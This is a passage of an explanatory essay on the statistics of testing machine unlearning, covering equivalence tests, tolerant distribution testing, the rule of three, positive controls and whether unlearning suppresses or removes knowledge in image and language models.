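Chen and colleagues instead compare how well the models predict the deleted pictures. For each deleted picture, they rank the model's error among the errors of several models that never trained on that picture. The average rank, scaled from 0 to 1, should be about 0.5 if the model's errors are typical of models that never trained on the pictures. A low value means that the model predicts the deleted pictures better than expected. With the removable part switched off, MoME scored 0.538, 0.487 and 0.494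 on three benchmarks. On the first benchmark, switching it on lowered the score to 0.100, the lowest possible value in that experiment.

The retrained models' scores on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.085, almost six times what a simple calculation predicted. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the test can resolve a shift of about 0.17, or two standard deviations. With two other types of network, the standard deviation was above 0.23, so even a complete leak might not stand out. They concede that the test can't resolve anything for these networks, although their average scores, which were near one half, might have looked excellent to a reader who saw nothing else.

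They also tested the method on models that they had deliberately trained on some of the people who should have been excluded. The average score revealed the leak when a model had trained on 5% of these people, but not when it had trained on 2%. But when the researchers ranked people individually in the 2% case, all 14 who had been left in were among the 15 most suspicious out of 676.

Chen and colleagues write that "two close numerical values do not establish equivalence". They compared MoME with five retrained models on 12 measures, and ten of the results were within 1.5 standard deviations of the retrained models' average. For one result that was further out, they explicitly don't claim equivalence. Being within 1.5 standard deviations doesn't establish equivalence either, because the more the retrained models vary, the easier it is to fall within that range. Better evidence comes from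 attacks that try to tell whether a picture was in the training data, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores for MoME and the retrained models never differed by more than 0.032. Even after adding the uncertainty of about 0.05 that Chen and colleagues give for one benchmark, the difference stays below 0.1, though they didn't set that margin beforehand.

### Why closeness takes more data than difference

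For a single accuracy score, showing equivalence takes only slightly more questions than detecting a difference. Showing that two whole distributions are close is much harder. Computer scientists study this problem as *tolerant testing*, in which the tester must decide whether two distributions are at most a small distance ε<sub>1</sub> apart or at least a larger distance ε<sub>2</sub> apart. Ordinary testing is the special case where ε<sub>1</sub> is zero, so the distributions are either identical or far apart. *Testing Product Distributions* (2020) calls this a drawback because real data distributions are most likely never exactly equal.

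Suppose each model picks its answer from *n* possibilities and the tester sees only samples. If both distances are fixed, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the number of samples needed in the hardest cases as roughly

*n*<sup>2/3</sup> to distinguish identical distributions from distant ones

*n* / log *n* to distinguish close distributions from distant ones

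The second figure comes from work by Valiant and Valiant. Canonne and colleagues found that, between these extremes, the number of extra samples needed depends on ε<sub>1</sub>/ε<sub>2</sub>² rather than on the ratio of the two distances. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens illustrates how the gap grows. The numbers leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Identical or distant? | Close or distant? |
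|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,000 | 1,400 | 4,600 |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 1.8 million | 120 million |
| Three tokens | 125 trillion | 2.5 billion | 3.9 trillion |

The test that needs fewer samples works by counting repeats. If the two distributions are identical, the same answer turns up in both samples about as often as it turns up twice within one sample. The tester can check this without learning how common each answer is. A tester who tolerates small differences can't rely on this comparison, because a tolerable difference in a few common answers can change it more than an unacceptably large difference spread over millions of rare ones. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to learn something about the rare answers, and most of them won't appear until the sample is almost as large as the number of possible answers.

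These are worst cases, and real models concentrate most of their probability on far fewer answers. A tester can also choose a distance that can be estimated from fewer samples. Estimating MMD to a given accuracy does not require a larger sample when more answers are possible, so Liu and Gandy's test avoids this problem. But MMD can be small despite a sharp local difference, such as the unusual output about one person in Ribero's example.

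A developer who has both models' weights can avoid most of the problem, because the weights give the exact probability of any answer. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of answers. For models *P* and *Q*, it equals

average of max(0, 1 − *Q*(answer)/*P*(answer)) over answers sampled from *P*

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 sampled answers give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many answers are possible. The developer can make this estimate for a single prompt or draw a new prompt for each answer from a chosen collection. Neither an outside auditor who sees only the text nor a developer without a retrained model to compare with can make it.

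## What "capability removed" claims leave untested

A developer who has both models' weights can measure very precisely how far apart their answers are, but only on the prompts chosen for the test. Every other equivalence test has the same limit. A confidence interval accounts for the chance that different prompts *from the same collection* would have given a different result, but not for other kinds of prompts, other settings or unmeasured effects. If an unlearned model matches a retain-only model within one point on 20,000 multiple-choice questions, that is no statistical evidence about the essays it writes for users.

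*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that testers anticipate a wider range of uses, including open-ended writing. K-Bench partly does this by checking an agent's reasoning and summaries as well as its final answers. The choice of questions also matters, because a model may still be able to infer a fact that it no longer outputs directly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related knowledge can make unlearning much less effective, even when the target fact seems to be gone. For example, a model that doesn't output where somebody works may still retain information about who their colleagues are and where those colleagues work.

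When developers say that a capability is gone, they usually rely on evidence that the model either scored no better than guessing or never did the forbidden thing in some number of attempts.

### Accuracy at chance

Suppose an unlearned model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 26% right. Guessing gives 25% on average, and it gives 26% or more about a quarter of the time, so the developer reports that accuracy is at chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 23.3% to 28.7%. The guessing correction from the triangle test, adapted to four options, shows what that allows. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then on average

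score = 1/4 + (3/4) × *k*

The best estimate of *k* is 1.3%, but the top of the interval corresponds to about 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 answers. Those 50 could be scattered across the test or all be about the topic the developer most wanted to remove.

The correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. It might instead rule out one wrong option and guess among the other three. The same interval would allow such partial knowledge on about 45% of the questions.

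Adding questions makes a test more sensitive, but only slowly. A developer needs about 21,000 questions to show with 80% power that a model knows less than 1% of the answers, even if it knows none.

A model can score 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and still have the knowledge being tested. If it picks option A every time, it will score about 25% when the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions. A score well below 25% is evidence that the model still has the knowledge, because it needs some information about the right answer to avoid it so consistently. A model that never saw the forget set can score above 25% if some of the wrong options are implausible, so a retain-only model's score, where one exists, is a better reference than chance.

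### None in 300 attempts

If a model does something at a true rate of *p*, the probability of never seeing it in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A developer who sees no harmful answers in 300 attempts can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

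Kaur calculated how often published sets of test prompts would miss a rare problem. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts will elicit no harmful answers 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites older work showing that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes very many trials. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure.

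Whether 1% is too much depends on how much harm a single failure does and how often people can try. If a chatbot recites a paragraph of a copyrighted novel in 1% of conversations about the book, the publisher might well accept that. If it reveals a private address 1% of the time, someone who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of getting the address at least once, which is all they need. The same goes for instructions for making a pathogen.

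So a developer who finds no failures should also report the upper limit on the failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports such a limit when it checks an automated evaluation procedure for false alarms. It found none in 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, below the tolerance of 20% set in advance. The paper labels this result "SAFETY CONFIRMED", which sounds stronger than a false-alarm rate of up to one in seven, though the paper also says the result isn't a guarantee for unseen kinds of component.

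The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the situations that matter. Testers can violate this assumption by trying each prompt too few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeatedly sent models the same prompts with fixed settings, and every model sometimes failed. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, three attempts will all look safe 86% of the time.

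Testers can also wrongly conclude that a capability was removed if they try too few different prompts. If the model either can or can't do a given task, 30 attempts at each of ten tasks count as only ten attempts. Even if they all fail, the model could still be capable of up to 26% of such tasks.

Published results of zero don't always include enough detail to interpret them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result per developer where it could find one. OpenAI's count came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. The paper also warns that "0%" may not mean zero if the developer gives neither the number of attempts nor the rounding rule. For example, two successes in 500 attempts would be 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

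### Could the test have detected it?

A long record without failures is little evidence that a capability was removed if the test couldn't have detected it. Clinical researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity*. The FDA's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains why it matters most in trials that aim to show similarity. Finding one drug better than another shows that the trial can detect a difference, but finding them equivalent doesn't, because two drugs also produce similar results if neither worked.

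Equivalence testing protects against only some kinds of careless work. Noisy measurements make equivalence harder to show, but the FDA points out that errors that shrink the observed difference, such as patients not taking their medicine, make it easier. Tests of models have the same weakness. If a faulty scoring program marks every answer wrong, both models get zero on every question and pass an equivalence test at any margin.

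The remedy is a *positive control*, a case with a known effect, like the model that Ferrara trained to report alterations. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) describes how this works for drugs that might lengthen the QT interval, the time that the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset. Regulators worry about an increase of around five milliseconds, so researchers also test a drug known to lengthen the interval, and the trial must detect its effect. Detecting a very large effect wouldn't show that the trial could detect an increase of five milliseconds. The guidance therefore calls for evidence that the trial can detect an effect close to that threshold.

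For unlearning, a developer can at minimum give the original model the same test. If that model can answer 80% of four-option questions without guessing, it should get about 85% right. Such a score would show that the questions and scoring work, but nearly any test would detect that much knowledge. A model that can still answer 5% without guessing would average only 28.75%, and on 1,000 questions its score would be significantly above chance about 84% of the time. At 2%, that falls to 27%. The developer can check these calculations on a model that has only partly lost the capability, such as one retrained on a small piece of the forget set or a copy saved partway through unlearning.

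Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built a graded control of this kind. Their measure estimates how much knowledge remains inside a model, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). They tried it on Llama models that had trained on different amounts of the invented-author data from Maini and colleagues' benchmark:

| Share of the forget set that the model never saw | Score, 1 billion weights | Score, 8 billion weights |
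|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows come out near 0 and 1 because those two models define the scale. Only the middle rows are a real test, and their scores are about right. The table doesn't include a model that saw only 5% or 10% of the forget set, which is the case that matters most for a claim that the knowledge is gone.

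Controls can also show which measures are too insensitive to use. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) took 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it, and calculated how often each measure would rank a model with the knowledge above one without. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a model's answer and the right one, was right 79% of the time. The truth ratio, which is used to calculate forget quality, was right 95% of the time, so a null result based on ROUGE deserves less trust than one based on the truth ratio. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same check to measures for models that handle pictures as well as text.

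Including the 30 models without the knowledge guards against the opposite mistake, in which a test "detects" knowledge that a model doesn't have. This can happen if the test itself supplies the missing information, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends that testers supply as little information as possible.

### Suppressed or removed?

The original model is an imperfect positive control because it answers freely. An unlearned model may still have the knowledge but not show it, so a test that detects the knowledge in the original model could miss it in the unlearned one.

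*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses the term *behavioural suppression* for cases where a model stops producing information under standard prompts but may still hold the knowledge in its weights. The survey distinguishes suppression from deeper changes that weaken or remove the knowledge itself, and classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression. The distinction matters in practice because researchers have recovered capabilities that developers appeared to have removed.

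The image classifiers that Habbati and colleagues tested for equivalence show how much can survive suppression. After unlearning, their accuracy on the forgotten class was 0%. To see what remained, the researchers averaged a network's internal activity over five pictures from a class, such as frogs, and checked whether its activity for new frog pictures was closer to that average than to the averages for other classes.

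| Network (CIFAR-10) | Forgotten pictures recognised from internal activity |
|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 94.3% |
| After the standard unlearning method | 93.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

The unlearned network is about 52 points above the retrained one and only a point below the original. By this measure, unlearning changed the answers and almost nothing else.

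The retrained network never saw a labelled frog, but what it learned from other animals still helps to pick frogs out. When Habbati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity, it recognised frogs 91.8% of the time in the retrained network and 98.0% of the time in the unlearned one. Most of the 98.0% would therefore be there without any memory of the class, though an auditor who saw only that figure might take it as strong evidence that the unlearned network still remembered frogs.

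On CIFAR-100, the five-picture test found no significant gap between the unlearned and retrained networks, but the trained classifier found a gap of about five points (92.5% against 87.4%). Habbati and colleagues then restricted the unlearning to the network's earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, but the five-picture score was 59.0% instead of 25.5%. So two networks can have similar accuracy on the forgotten class and still differ a lot internally, and a network can match the retrained one on one internal measure but not on another. These were small image classifiers that had to forget an entire class, so the numbers don't carry over to language models.

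### What an internal difference means

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared seven unlearning methods with ten retrained models, also on CIFAR-10. They scored how similarly two networks represent the same pictures internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84 on pictures of the forgotten class. The table shows four of the methods, and its third column gives the result of an attack designed to infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on particular pictures.

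| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Attack | Similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 4.2% | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0% | 4.9% | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 10.8% | 0.627 |

All four methods match retraining perfectly on accuracy, but all are well outside the retrained models' range on similarity. SCRUB ended up further from the retrained models than the original model was. Yong and colleagues kept one extra retrained model out of the reference group, and it was within the range, so the test doesn't reject everything. They count a model outside the range as inconsistent with retraining, but for a model inside it they report only that they detected no difference, which they say doesn't certify forgetting.

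However, the outputs didn't fully match either. In the attack column, Amnesiac and SSD score far below a retrained model and SCRUB scores above it, so a better output test would have raised doubts about these methods without anyone inspecting the models' internals.

A difference inside a model also doesn't show that knowledge remains. Yong and colleagues prove that a model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one while representing the data differently. For example, doubling every internal value and halving the weights that read those values leaves the outputs the same, without the model learning or remembering anything. Lee and colleagues found that the same kind of similarity score correctly ranked language models with the knowledge against those without it only 65% of the time, compared with 97% for their own measure. Amnesiac had by far the lowest similarity in the table,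 yet it was the only one of the four methods in Yong and colleagues' recovery tests whose forgotten class never came back.

Lee and colleagues' measure asks more directly whether the knowledge is still usable. They run the original model on a question and replace its internal activity at one layer with the unlearned model's. If the original can still produce the answer, the information must have survived in what they put in. They compare the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop when the replacement comes from a retain-only model:

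erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model ÷ drop with the retain-only model

They limit this ratio to between 0 and 1, then average it over the layers that hold the knowledge. One model they tested had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. Its average score was 0.076, so nearly all the knowledge was still there. The score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other type. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would have thought the method had erased more than half of what it was supposed to.

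Internal tests can miss knowledge too. For one question whose answer was "historical fiction", a popular technique that decodes each layer through the model's own output step gave an erasure score of 0.80, while Lee and colleagues' measure gave 0.21. They explain that unlearning had rearranged the internal activity so that the output step could no longer decode it, though the original model's later layers still could. Null results from internal tests therefore need a positive control as much as null results from the model's answers.

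### When outputs are enough

One reply is that users see only what a model writes. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, argues that suppression may be enough in many deployments if the model no longer reproduces the information under expected use. It still says removal should remain a central research goal. Yong and colleagues agree that output measures are useful when outsiders can't inspect the model's internals.

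This seems right for a company that runs a model on its own servers and wants to stop ordinary customers from coming across someone's private details. What remains in the weights doesn't affect those customers, and realistic prompts are better evidence of what they will see than any internal measure. But "expected use" has to include the customer who asks 300 times. The reply also fails if the company has promised to delete the data from the model itself, or if it publishes the weights, since anyone can then inspect and alter them.

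A developer in the first position can limit its claim to what the tests support, for example that the model revealed the details in fewer than 1% of realistic conversations. "The capability has been removed" is a claim about the inside of the model, and for a large commercial model there is usually no retain-only version to compare it with. Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the retain-only version hardly changed their ranking of 150 unlearned models. But without it their scores had no fixed maximum, so a developer could tell which method had erased the most but not whether any had erased enough.
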